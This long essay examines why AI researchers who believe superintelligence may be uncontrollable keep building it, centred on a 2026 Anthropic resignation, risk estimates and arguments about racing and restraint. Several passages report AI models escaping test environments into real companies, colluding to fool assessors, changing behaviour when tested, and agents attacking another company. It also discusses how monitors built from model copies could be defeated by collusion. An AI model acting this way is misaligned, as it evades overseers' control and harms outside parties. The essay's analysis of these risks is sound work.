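# Why some AI researchers keep building systems they say may be uncontrollable

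## The question and the case that made it public

Many of the researchers who build advanced artificial intelligence say that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task, and that losing control of one could kill everyone. Yet they continue to make AI more capable. Why they do so was mostly a question for insiders until September 8, 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British researcher, resigned from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In a thread on X, quoted at length in Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?*, he accused Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives". He also raised the obvious objection himself, asking why the people building AI are still doing so if they truly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Two researchers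 still at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, responded publicly within about a day, and neither disputed the warning.

The thread drew more than 110 million views within days and set off a political argument. The exchange is useful for understanding motive because three people with inside knowledge agreed on the danger, yet Coxon left while Hubinger and Marks stayed.

### Capabilities work and safety work

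Coxon worked on pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, in which researchers feed the model huge amounts of text, images and code. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, says in Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* that "Jacob is building the brain", which other people then train to behave. Pretraining is clearly capabilities work, meaning research and engineering that makes AI systems more capable. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its successful attempts, also counts, as does automating AI research.

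Hubinger and Marks do safety research, which is meant to make AI systems controllable, aligned or harder to misuse. According to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Hubinger leads alignment science at Anthropic and Marks leads its Cognitive Oversight team. Part of Hubinger's work has been attacking the company's own safety methods to show how they could fail.

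Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend. Control means people's ability to correct, limit or shut down an AI system, even one more capable than they are. A perfectly aligned system might do no harm even if nobody could switch it off, and a badly aligned one might do no harm if its operators could contain it. The danger comes when both alignment and control fail. Marks gave a recent small-scale example in which models from more than one developer had hacked their way out of secure test environments and into real companies, though nobody had asked them to.

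### What the three researchers said

Coxon predicted systems that could soon "hack anything" and acquire real power and resources. He said that executives and senior researchers soften their language for the press and express more fear in private. He answered his own question differently for each company. He wrote that many people at OpenAI have not deeply taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have, he wrote, but they believe that no one else will act responsibly and that they must therefore build such systems first, despite the risk.

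He thought this was a bad bet, because people should be extraordinarily confident that no better path exists before they try to solve alignment at speed. He thought it had become more feasible for American companies to agree on pace, and that preventing a global race might take a measure as drastic as a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, though he did not ask for AI research to end.

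Coxon explained his decision to leave in an interview with TIME's Harry Booth (2026), *He Helped Build Powerful AI at OpenAI and Anthropic*, which The Bhutanese reprinted. He said he left because he sensed that things were speeding up and were not under control, not because of any single breakthrough. Before leaving, he had talked to many colleagues and found broad agreement about the risks. He thought they stayed because of an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which the race was happening anyway and the best thing a person could do was make their own work as safe as possible. He added that OpenAI had many more people who were there just for the money or had not thought much about the stakes.

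All of this is Coxon's interpretation of other people's motives, and he had reason to judge them harshly. But he told Axios' *Scoop* that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He worried that competitive pressure might later lead companies to skip steps in oversight. He also worried about what he called "excessive paranoia" towards OpenAI and China, which can help people justify pressing on. By November his tone had hardened. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026) reports him saying at a Stanford event that the companies want to go as fast as possible and make insincere statements about slowing down so that their employees do not leave en masse.

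Hubinger replied, "We really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", and put the chance above 10% within the next decade. He said he believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to".

He then narrowed the claim, saying that he thought the risk from present models was low but worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. He said that this was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Coxon likewise told CNN that current models carry no risk of extinction because they are not intelligent enough to outsmart people to that degree, as International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports. But Entrepreneur's *The Anthropic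 Researcher Who Quit Over AI Fears Isn't the Only One* quotes him telling The Wall Street Journal that by the end of 2027 "things could be out of control already".

Hubinger did not say why he stays. Marks, who stressed that he was not writing on Anthropic's behalf, wrote that AI developers in general continue because of commercial incentives and because they believe they are in a race with less responsible developers, who would abuse the technology or build it less safely. His own reason was that he hopes his safety research will make extinction, or something about as bad, less likely. An explanation of why the industry continues may therefore not explain why he does.

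Marks was blunter than Hubinger about the state of the science. He wrote that developers have methods that nudge AIs towards better behaviour but none that can robustly align them. The plan, insofar as one exists, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align today's models. He also wrote that more senior employees are generally more worried, though this is one insider's impression, and that many staff desperately want to slow down. He had signed an open letter to that end himself.

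### What a figure like 10% means

Researchers call such an estimate a p(doom), short for "probability of doom", where doom means human extinction or a comparable catastrophe caused by AI. It is a personal judgement, because there are no past superintelligences from which to calculate it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that Hubinger was giving a personal estimate, not a company forecast, and that many serious researchers would put the number far lower.

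The figures are also hard to compare because people attach them to different events. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reports that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, has put the chance that AI causes human extinction at 10% to 20%. It also reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 25% for things going "really, really badly", which might include outcomes short of extinction. Some estimates are conditional. The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* reports that Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% unless governments regulate more strongly or the companies coordinate a slowdown. The newspaper attaches the same condition to Hubinger's figure, but Hubinger's post states none.

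### The terms on which Coxon left

Coxon had known the argument for worrying about AI since school, where he read Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He joined OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for people new to the field and went to work on pretraining. A friend tried to talk him out of that work because it could be dangerous for the world, but he kept doing it. He told the reporters of the Hindustan Times profile that he had assumed governments would coordinate to slow development if that became necessary. So for most of three years, Coxon was himself an example of the puzzle he later made famous. When Booth asked whether he regretted the work, he said "definitely", and added that it takes some time to absorb emotionally that it might all go wrong.

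Earlier in 2026 he moved to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety, and he stayed for four months. About a week before he resigned, he switched from pretraining to safety research, but The Free Press Journal reports that his "feeling of impending doom" persisted.

Anthropic's employees must stay six months before they own their shares. Coxon left two months short of that and took no Anthropic equity with him, when the company was preparing a stock-market listing that could value it at close to $2 trillion. He told Axios that he therefore had nothing to gain from inflating Anthropic's valuation. That answers the suspicion that the warning was marketing, at least for his own financial gain. He still has a financial interest in AI because he kept his shares in OpenAI, though he has not disclosed how many he holds.

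Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist, pressed Coxon on those shares in November. In the exchange that gave NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* its title, Coxon agreed that they were "blood money" and said he would donate the proceeds if he thought for a moment that it would change anything. This is close to the reasoning he had attacked in September, when he asked researchers whether they should keep their heads down because "it's happening anyway". He also said he was not sure he had been right to leave, since he might have more impact by staying and doing safety research, and he left open the possibility of going back.

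### Three readings of "cannot be controlled"

Reports of the exchange often ran together claims that have quite different consequences.

- **Control is impossible in principle.** Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, holds this view. He argues that less intelligent agents cannot keep permanent control of more intelligent ones, so that no amount of research will produce a reliable method. If he is right, the only safe course is never to build a superintelligence.
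- **Nobody knows a method today.** This is a report on the present state of the science, and it would stop being true on the day somebody found a method. It gives a reason to do research, and a reason not to build superintelligence before the research succeeds.
- **The field is not on track to find a method in time.** This compares two speeds. To hold it, a person needs a view of how soon superintelligence will arrive as well as a view of how hard alignment is. Slowing capabilities work would help even if safety work went no faster.

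Hubinger said that Anthropic has no plan for alignment today, which is consistent with the claim that no method is known. Axios paraphrased him as saying that the company has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control, but he spoke of alignment, not control. He hedged the claim about timing by saying "not clearly on track", which is weaker than "clearly not on track". He was speaking only of his own company, not the whole field, and he did not say that control is impossible.

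Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the same week, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment than they have now. He says most people could then die. Like Hubinger, he allows that someone may find a method first. A researcher who thinks control is impossible and works on capabilities anyway would be much harder to understand than one who shares Hubinger's or Christiano's view.

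### The puzzle as three propositions

Stripped of the personalities, the puzzle is that three things seem to be true of the same person:

1. The person believes that superintelligence could well escape human control and kill everyone.
2. The person does work that brings superintelligence nearer.
3. The person does not want that outcome.

The second proposition plainly applied to Coxon while he worked on pretraining. Hubinger and Marks could deny that it applies to them because they work on safety, but they do that work inside a frontier company, meaning one that trains the most capable models.

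Even where all three hold, they do not contradict one another. Let *r* be the risk of catastrophe if a given researcher stays in the job, and *s* the risk if the researcher leaves. Hubinger's "more than 10%" is an estimate of *r* only. If the company would replace a departing engineer within a month with someone just as good, *s* is about equal to *r* and leaving achieves nothing. If the replacement would be more careless, leaving raises the risk. The wish to avoid catastrophe gives the researcher a reason to stop only if *s* is lower than *r*, and even then the reduction has to outweigh whatever good the work does. So a conflict needs a further premise, such as that the person's stopping would lower the risk.

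The other candidate is that taking part is wrong whatever its effect. A soldier who refuses to join a firing squad doesn't have to show that his refusal will save the prisoner. Coxon seems to have felt something like this when he first decided to leave. International Business Times quotes him as saying, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore". His doubts in November were about impact, and so about *r* and *s*. He appears to have held both standards at different times, and they can give different answers.

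Commentators on the resignation mostly took one premise or the other for granted. Mint's *Anthropic's warnings of a possible AI doom scenario are out of whack* calls Anthropic's position a contradiction, because the company warns of mass destruction while building the technology that might cause it. The Next Web saw a trap rather than hypocrisy, arguing that nobody involved believes they can stop alone, since stopping would hand the lead to whoever worries least. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the race to superintelligence who posts as So8res (2026), asks whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you would do it more safely than your competitors. He says he has no confident answer, but he holds that anyone who takes on the job also takes on a greater duty to do everything in their power to change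 the circumstances that seem to require it.

There are four kinds of explanation. The first is that there is no real contradiction, because researchers judge the danger small, distant or solvable enough to justify the work. The second is that building superintelligence is the right response to the danger, because someone less careful would otherwise build it first. The third is that competition between companies, high pay and responsibility spread over thousands of people keep researchers in jobs they might not otherwise choose. The fourth is that researchers sincerely believe the systems may be uncontrollable but do not act on that belief.

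## The view that there is no real contradiction

The puzzle arises only if the same person believes these systems may be uncontrollable, helps build them and dreads the outcome. Some people doubt that many researchers fit this description. Others say that the belief is more hedged than the headlines suggest, or that it is really a sales pitch.

### Believers and builders

Most people who work on machine learning have nothing to do with superintelligence. The computer scientist Cal Newport points out in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that the AI systems used to beat people at games, study proteins and drive cars in cities owe very little to large language models, the text-trained systems that OpenAI and Anthropic build. Someone who improves a protein model has no fear that conflicts with the job. Much of the work on language models also looks harmless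 up close. Newport notes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay* that millions of programmers use agents built on these models to write and debug code. OpenAI scanned tens of millions of records of such agents at work and found no high-severity incidents.

Loose language hides the difference between the groups. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone*, the blogger Sean Goedecke defends the sincerity of "AI researchers", but he explains in a footnote that he uses the term roughly as a synonym for "AI safetyist" and "rationalist", meaning anyone who thinks there is a chance that AI kills everyone. Every AI researcher holds that view by his definition, so his defense doesn't show what the engineers who train the models believe.

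The September exchange at Anthropic partly fits this picture, because Hubinger and Marks do safety work and Coxon, who did build, left. Still, it may be too simple to divide the people at a frontier company into those who worry and those who build.

But the two groups overlap at the top. Altman, who runs OpenAI, and Amodei, who runs Anthropic, decide what their companies train, and both signed the one-sentence statement of May 2023 that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority". If the split were clean, senior staff would worry less, but Marks's impression is that they worry more. Ordinary machine-learning researchers don't generally dismiss the risk either. The typical respondent to a 2022 survey cited by Fortune (2026) put the chance of extinction or something similarly severe at 5%.

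Some people belong to both groups. In an online discussion about whether staff at AI companies should speak out, one OpenAI employee wrote that dangerous superintelligence is likely the greatest threat to humanity, and also that accelerating capabilities at OpenAI felt good. The split therefore explains the apparent contradiction for most of the field, but not for some of the people with the most influence over what happens.

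### A belief with an "if" in it

The OpenAI employee saw no conflict between those two statements, because the odds of superintelligence killing or disempowering people in the next few decades seemed tiny. The employee argued that killing everyone on Earth is very hard, that few people want to do it, and that many will work to prevent it once they see what such systems are like. The employee stressed that these odds already account for humanity's response.

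The risk of catastrophe from a superintelligence that nobody knows how to control is the probability that someone builds one, multiplied by the probability of catastrophe if they do. Suppose two researchers agree that building one with today's methods would almost certainly end in disaster, and both put the second probability at 90%. If one thinks there is a 1 in 20 chance that anyone will get that far without better methods, that researcher's overall estimate is 4.5%. If the other thinks the chance is 1 in 2, the estimate is 45%. Both could sign the same warning about today's methods and still have very different reasons for continuing their work.

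People who see a flat contradiction tend to leave out the conditions or probabilities that researchers attach to their warnings. Amodei has not said that AI is going to end humanity. He gave a 1 in 4 chance of things going really badly and a 3 in 4 chance of things going well. Yet Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* reports that David Sacks, a former technology adviser to President Trump, told CBS News that it made no sense to run a frontier company "if you think Frontier AI is going to end humanity".

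Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer science professor who works on OpenAI's alignment team, gives more technical grounds for optimism. AI developers regularly have one copy of a model watch another for misconduct, and Barak says this works, even though it would be very unwise for a professor to let a student supervise his twin brother's exam.

His explanation is that current models basically do whatever task they are given. If a developer tells one copy to do X and another to report how well the first did it, each does its own job. Monitors make mistakes, but because they do not collude, a developer who wants more certainty can run several of them with different prompts. This would be useless if models had their own agenda that carried over from one prompt to the next, because a hundred monitors watching one agent would all coordinate with it on what to report.

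Barak names two developments that would undermine the argument. Models might begin to behave in ways that only persistent long-term goals could explain, with the same goals showing up whether a model was acting or monitoring. He wants developers to test and monitor for this. Companies might also stop running many separate copies with limited information and deploy one all-seeing system that everybody talks to, which he thinks would be a bad idea. He also holds that no model in existence when he wrote, including GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, could cause human extinction, whether through misalignment or misuse.

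He gives no clear odds of his own. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), on his blog Windows on Theory, he writes that AI could quite possibly bring a golden age, with most cancers gone and human lifespans doubled. The rest of the essay is about how things might go wrong. He takes seriously the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a series of increasingly capable AI systems emerges inside companies and national-security institutions, but he thinks that what researchers have learned in the last few years makes it less likely, and that warning signs would appear along the way.

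Barak has also said that he does not support a ban or a pause on AI development, though he called his reasons too complex for a comment thread. The OpenAI employee who gave the tiny odds argued that a pause would deprive people of AI's benefits, break promises, and let computing power pile up unused, so that progress would leap ahead once the pause ended. The same employee would happily support banning dangerous superintelligence in advance.

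I find this the most respectable of the ways out, and it is still only as good as its forecast.

Barak's evidence concerns models that people can still outwit, and events have already cast some doubt on it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic lists ‘existential risks to humanity’ as one of its risk factors* describes reports that OpenAI models worked together to break out of their test environments and used abandoned websites to communicate and to fool assessors. This is a kind of collusion, but agents helping one another with a task differs from a monitor covering up for the agent it watches. Anthropic also says in its share prospectus that models may notice when they are being tested and change their behavior. If so, the warning signs Barak relies on could be hard to see.

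Counting on society to respond also has a weakness. Coxon counted on governments to respond while he worked on pretraining, and he later regretted the work.

The "if" also helps only those who expect it to turn out well. Hubinger does not clearly expect that, and his figure is still above 10%. *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026) quotes a September 12 essay in which Amodei wrote that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could "greatly reduce the risk". This implies that the present pace is more dangerous than it needs to be. Neither man contradicts himself by continuing his work. But most of the people exposed to a 10% chance of everyone being killed never agreed to take it, and the researchers' consistency does not justify exposing them to it.

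### Warnings as advertising

The most cynical explanation is that the warnings sell the product. Michael Serazio, who studies media at Boston College, makes this case well in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* (2026) because his argument doesn't require anyone to be lying. He accepts that the risks can be real, but argues that an alarmist warning can also be an advertisement, whether or not the speaker intends it. AI is enormously expensive and its business model is still speculative, so investors have to believe that they are paying for the most powerful technology in history. Warnings that AI could end civilization support that belief, since a technology that powerful could presumably also do routine work like answering emails.

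The timing lends the suspicion some support. Anthropic submitted a confidential draft of its share registration on June 1, 2026. Coxon resigned on September 8, and Amodei's essay appeared four days later. The company filed its public *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and trading began on November 19. The sale raised $81.3 billion.

The charge also has a political form, which is that companies stoke fear to get rules that only they can afford to follow. DMNews' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”* (2026) reports that Sacks has long accused Anthropic of using safety fears for political advantage. Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, attacks the company from the other side, saying that its leaders warn in public about recursive self-improvement while boasting to prospective investors that it is their "competitive advantage".

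### Newport's objection

Newport thinks the companies are frightening people with something they cannot make. In his view, nobody knows how to build a superintelligence, or even whether one is possible, and making language models larger will not be nearly enough. He also dismisses the idea that models will reach superintelligence by improving themselves, which he calls a trope that futurists have peddled since the 1960s.

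He argues that people should fear a narrower kind of system, the agent, which is an ordinary program that repeatedly prompts a language model for the next step and carries it out. An agent becomes hazardous when developers give it hacking tools, remove the model's safeguards, put few checks on its actions and leave it running for days without supervision. He says this is how OpenAI's agents came to attack the AI company Hugging Face in the summer. He expects more cyber mayhem of this kind rather than extinction.

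Newport attributes Anthropic's and OpenAI's work on these agents to ideology rather than profit, although his argument is often grouped with the marketing charge. He thinks the companies could drop the agents with essentially no effect on their projected revenue. The more he talks to sources connected to the companies, the more he believes that a commitment to futurist ideas drives their behavior.

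Newport's technical claim is too confident. A reader replied under his post that frontier models had gone from scoring about 2% on ARC-AGI-3, a hard reasoning test, to mastering it during 2026. A test score does not prove that superintelligence is near, but it makes it harder to be sure that "many, many key technical innovations" still stand in the way. Newport is also unfair when he writes that the Anthropic researchers declared no interest in stopping, since Marks had signed a letter calling for a slowdown. Even if Newport is right about the technology and the researchers are mistaken about the danger, they are still building systems they believe are dangerous.

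### Testing the marketing charge

The warnings began before there was anything to market, which counts against the view that they are marketing. Goedecke traces them to the mid-2000s and notes that Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and influential writer on AI risk, has published papers since at least 2008 saying that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. Altman wrote in February 2015, almost a year before OpenAI existed, that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". That June he said that AI would probably "sort of lead to the end of the world", but that there would be great companies in the meantime. Scientific American's *Why I’m Suing OpenAI, the Creator of ChatGPT* recalls the remark but concedes that he was probably joking.

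This rules out selling a chatbot as the original motive, but not recruiting staff and raising money for a new laboratory, which Altman was about to do. Some critics think he used the fear while it was useful and dropped it later.

Altman's later statements are at least compatible with that. Yudkowsky and Soares wrote a book against the race to superintelligence, and its companion website has a page titled *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders to increase status*. According to that page, when Altman addressed Congress in 2023, he left out the threat to humanity's existence and listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic impacts. Someone using extinction to win favorable rules would be unlikely to leave it out when speaking to the people who write them. Yet Altman signed the extinction statement the same year, so he had not stopped raising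 the risk publicly. His 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* does not mention extinction.

The behavior of other technology firms also fits poorly with the marketing theory. If fear sold AI, the firms with the most AI to sell should have spread it. At the end of 2024, Elon Musk was the only serving head of a very large technology firm who had said outright that AI threatens human existence. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fear of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the idea overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said he had never worried about the technology, and in 2026 he was still calling the fears a "distraction". These firms have other businesses to protect, so their interests may differ from Anthropic's. Serazio's own research also suggests that companies don't rely on fear when they pay to advertise AI. He studied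 more than seventy AI commercials and found themes of empowerment and efficiency.

As for favorable regulation, Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed California's Senate Bill 1047 in 2024. The bill was the first serious attempt in the United States to impose binding safety rules on frontier AI.

### What the warnings cost

In *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026), a Semafor business columnist called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" for a company about to sell shares. Anthropic's 261-page prospectus had 80 pages on risks and 48 on the business. The risk section is weak evidence about motive either way, because securities law requires a company to tell buyers what could go wrong.

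The political reaction is better evidence that warnings can harm those who give them. After Coxon's resignation, Sacks demanded that the share sale wait for an investigation, and Trump called the concerns of AI leaders "a hoax". Senator Elizabeth Warren wanted more scrutiny before the risks became tied to public markets. Anthropic did not play up the alarm but told reporters that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry", according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*, though it added that it had always been open about the risks. Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares.

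Anthropic's share sale succeeded despite the warnings. The company priced its shares at $83, above its projected range of $70 to $78, and they opened at $111.50. Nobody can know what they would have sold for without the warnings. Moran reports revenue of $33.2 billion in nine months, up from $2.5 billion a year earlier, which may be enough to explain the demand.

The clearest drawback of these warnings for the companies is that plaintiffs now cite them in court. On November 12, 2026, four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco Superior Court. Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* names them as Public Citizen, the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI. The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law and argue that the companies endanger public health and interfere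 with other people's computer systems. As evidence that the companies know the danger, they cite statements by the companies' leaders, including Amodei's 1 in 4 estimate and Musk's 2023 remark that AI could lead to "civilization destruction".

*AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that the complaint also cites a securities filing of November 10, in which Anthropic said that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Anthropic made the disclosure to protect itself from investors, and within two days its opponents had used it in the lawsuit. The plaintiffs want an immediate order forbidding the companies to develop or deploy anything more capable than their best current models. For a frontier company, that would be close to a ban on its main activity.

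The suit does not prove that the leaders were sincere. Musk spoke three years before it, and he may not have foreseen that anyone would use his words this way. Staying silent also carries legal risk, since the Hawaii resident who wrote the *Scientific American* article had earlier sued OpenAI, partly for failing to warn the public. But a lawyer worried about that risk would recommend careful wording in a prospectus, and would be unlikely to recommend that a chief executive estimate the probability of catastrophe.

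### What sincerity explains

Together, the tests make marketing a poor general explanation for the warnings. Some companies may still have used the warnings as marketing, and a company can profit from a fear that its staff honestly feel.

People can sincerely hold this fear and still be wrong. Goedecke says that those who have spent two decades spelling out their belief in it have earned the right to be treated as sincere, but he finds the idea too silly to believe fully. The book's companion website disagrees with him about the danger but makes the same distinction, arguing that whether executives gain from talking about danger has no bearing on whether it is real.

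Sincere belief in the danger makes it harder to explain why researchers carry on, because a cynic who had invented the danger would have no contradiction to explain. Some skeptics doubt that the belief is sincere, arguing that anyone who truly held it would be bombing data centers. Goedecke replies that nobody can bomb every data center in the world, and that many believers think an AI powerful enough to end humanity is also powerful enough to save it.

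## The view that building it is the right response to the danger

A researcher who fears superintelligence may see that fear as a reason to build it, because if it is coming anyway, it should come from people who take the danger seriously. In *Claude's Constitution*, which describes how Anthropic wants its models to think and behave, the company admits that its position is peculiar, since it is developing a technology it believes may be one of the most dangerous in history. Anthropic says this is not a contradiction and calls it "a calculated bet".

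The bet rests on four claims:

1. Someone will build superintelligence whether or not this person helps.
2. The outcome depends partly on which developer gets there first and how careful that developer is.
3. The person can tell which developers are more careful.
4. Helping a careful developer to lead removes more danger than the extra competition adds.

For someone who accepts all four, a greater danger is a stronger reason to join, but they would have no reason to build if everyone else stopped. The view can justify taking part in a race, but it leaves open whether there should be one.

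### Why a careful company wants to lead

In *Core views on AI safety* (2023), Anthropic explains why it thinks a company would fail at safety research if it studied only small, old models and left the frontier to others. Some of the worst dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods work only on large models. One is debate, in which AI systems argue a question so that a person can judge between them. Researchers also need to see how their methods hold up as models grow. If large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expects that only people who have them will be able to prove it.

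These are good reasons for having access to models near the frontier, but weaker reasons for leading. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research, but didn't release Claude until the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. So for a while the company did its research without leading the market.

The case for leading depends more on influence. Anthropic says in its constitution that commercial success gives it more influence on policy and industry norms. Mint quotes Amodei's hope that Anthropic will become "the pre-eminent company" so that it can "pull the ecosystem along with us". It also quotes a June 2026 post on self-improving AI in which Anthropic said that slowing down would be good unless it "lets the least cautious actors catch up technologically".

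Anthropic's 2023 essay did little to show whether competitors follow a careful leader. Andy Matuschak complains in his notes, *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, that the company never explains why other labs would take notice of its safety work. He also finds nothing about the incentives of its founders, funders and staff, all of whom would face strong pressure to speed up.

### Joe Carlsmith's decision

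Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, spent about seven years at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization, where he wrote about the risk that AI systems seek power over people. In November 2025 he joined Anthropic to work on Claude's character, and he later wrote significant parts of the constitution. Carlsmith (2025) explains the move at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* and sharply criticizes his new employer.

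He puts the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He thinks there is a serious chance that Anthropic causes that outcome or plays an important part in it, and that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone. He also thinks nobody has an adequate plan. The best plan he knows of is to get lucky or to have AI systems solve the problem, even though those systems may have faults that people cannot see and may even be working against people.

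He does not think cures or economic growth justify taking this risk now. He thinks the only viable justification for trying to build superintelligence is that someone else may build it instead. He thinks a wiser and better coordinated world would forbid every company, including Anthropic, from trying. But he does not think this obliges Anthropic to shut down on its own, much less that nobody worried about safety should work there.

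His case for Anthropic is that a frontier developer can do useful things that outsiders can't do, or can't do as well. It can publish alignment research on the best models, demonstrate alarming behavior, push for good regulation, or devote its computing power to automated safety research when the time comes. He weighs this against Anthropic's part in speeding up the race, and he feels worse when he imagines the field without the company. But he adds that the comparison depends on what its staff would be doing instead, and he distrusts any story in which Anthropic does the right thing at crippling cost to its business. He is less sure than he would like to be that the company does more good than harm.

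He then argues that the answer need not settle whether someone should work there. Someone who joins an organization usually strengthens whatever it is already doing, so joining a harmful one usually does harm, but a particular person's work can push the other way, and he includes Hubinger among his examples. This argument defends safety researchers far better than it defends people who work on pretraining, as Coxon did. People who make the next model more capable are strengthening what the company already does, so the case for their work depends on the company as a whole being a force for good.

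One reader replied that Carlsmith's essay reads as a full justification for *not* working at Anthropic and then concludes the opposite. It does read that way, but Carlsmith's complaints are about whether anyone should be building superintelligence, and he is deciding what to do while other people are building it.

### What the bet is worth in numbers

Some invented numbers show how much depends on each claim. Suppose superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe if a careless developer builds it first and a 15% risk if a careful one does. A researcher joins the careful developer and raises its chance of being first by 2 percentage points. Overall risk falls by 2% of the 15-point difference, or 0.3 points. If the careful developer's chance of being first rose from 40% to 42%, for example, total risk would fall from 24% to 23.7%.

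But the researcher's work may also speed up the race and leave every developer less time for safety. If that adds 0.3 points to the total risk, it cancels the gain, and if it adds more, the researcher has made things worse. In general, joining helps only if

*d* × (*R* − *C*) > *a*

where *d* is the rise in the careful developer's chance of being first, *R* and *C* are the risks from the careless and the careful developer, and *a* is the risk added by a faster race.

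Two points is a generous estimate for one person's effect. Anthropic has about 5,300 employees, according to The Week's *Anthropic: The 'responsible' AI company?* (2026). Even if together they raised the company's chance of being first from zero to 100%, each would add only about 0.02 points on average. With the same invented risks, that would reduce the overall risk by about 0.003 points. Among 8 billion people, that is more than 200,000 expected deaths prevented, which helps to explain why the argument appeals to people who think in expected values. But an equally small error about the effect on the race would mean as many additional expected deaths, and nobody can measure either effect nearly that precisely.

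The difference between 30% and 15% also depends on careful developers knowing how to reduce the risk. Mint asks why an "intelligence explosion" would be any safer if it started at Anthropic. If nobody knows how to align a superintelligence, a careful developer's risk might be 29%, and the researcher's 2 points would then lower the overall risk by only 0.02 percentage points. If control is impossible in principle, as Yampolskiy argues, they would not lower it at all.

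In 2023 Anthropic set out three possibilities for how hard AI safety might be. If it is easy, it hardly matters who builds advanced AI first. If it is hard but achievable, careful work could decide the outcome. If it is essentially impossible, nobody should build very advanced AI, and Anthropic's job is to prove the danger and warn others. Building AI in order to make it safer therefore helps mainly in the second case. Mowshowitz (2026) reaches a similar judgment in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. He writes that the company looks great to someone who thinks the problems are difficult but solvable with its methods, and that if they are much harder than that, the outlook is grim for everyone.

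### Whether someone will build it anyway

AI Impacts' *Let's think about slowing down AI* mocks people who think they might build a "god-machine" and remake the world but would call it delusional to try to coordinate a large number of people. History gives some support to restraint. According to *The history, epistemology and strategy of technological restraint*, societies have delayed or abandoned a surprising variety of technologies, including some that looked strategically valuable and nearly inevitable at the time. The essay does not claim that restraint over AI would be easy, or even wise.

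In March 2026, after joining Anthropic, Carlsmith returned to the question in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, which describes two hypothetical rival countries. If the first country builds superintelligence first, the chance of extinction is 50%, and if its rival does, the chance is 60%. If the first country expects its rival to rush, it has a strong reason to rush too. But if neither rushes, the risk might fall to 10%, so rushing to win would add 40 percentage points. The right choice therefore depends on what each country expects of the other, and a country that announces that its rivals will never slow down makes that more likely.

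He thinks restraint would be hard to keep up for decades. Governments can watch chip factories and data centers, but not ideas, and better algorithms have been halving the computing power needed for a given result about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could take a little over two years to catch up with a leader that had stopped, and one with a hundredth would need about four and a half. He also worries that an international body strong enough to enforce a halt could concentrate power dangerously, or that democracies would lose their lead to authoritarian governments.

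Still, he thinks a large coalition could probably delay superintelligence for a few years by controlling chips. That matters because the usual argument moves from "someone will build it eventually" to "someone will build it now" without justification. Amodei himself has written that one or two more years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

### One more competitor each time

OpenAI and Anthropic both began with a version of this argument. In 2015 Altman wrote to Musk that AI was almost certainly unstoppable and that it would be better if someone other than Google built it first. They helped found OpenAI that year. Amodei later left OpenAI, partly to concentrate on safety, and co-founded Anthropic in 2021. Each time, people who feared a careless race added a competitor to it. Anthropic's founders had also helped start the race. Several of them worked out the scaling laws, which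 showed that AI improves predictably with size and data, and the same team led the training of GPT-3.

The calculation with invented numbers also applies to a company. Suppose that every existing developer is careless, so the risk is 30%. A careful company then enters, with a 40% chance of being first and a 15% risk if it is, which lowers the total risk to 24%. If the added competition makes everyone hurry and raises each developer's risk by a quarter, the total returns to 30%.

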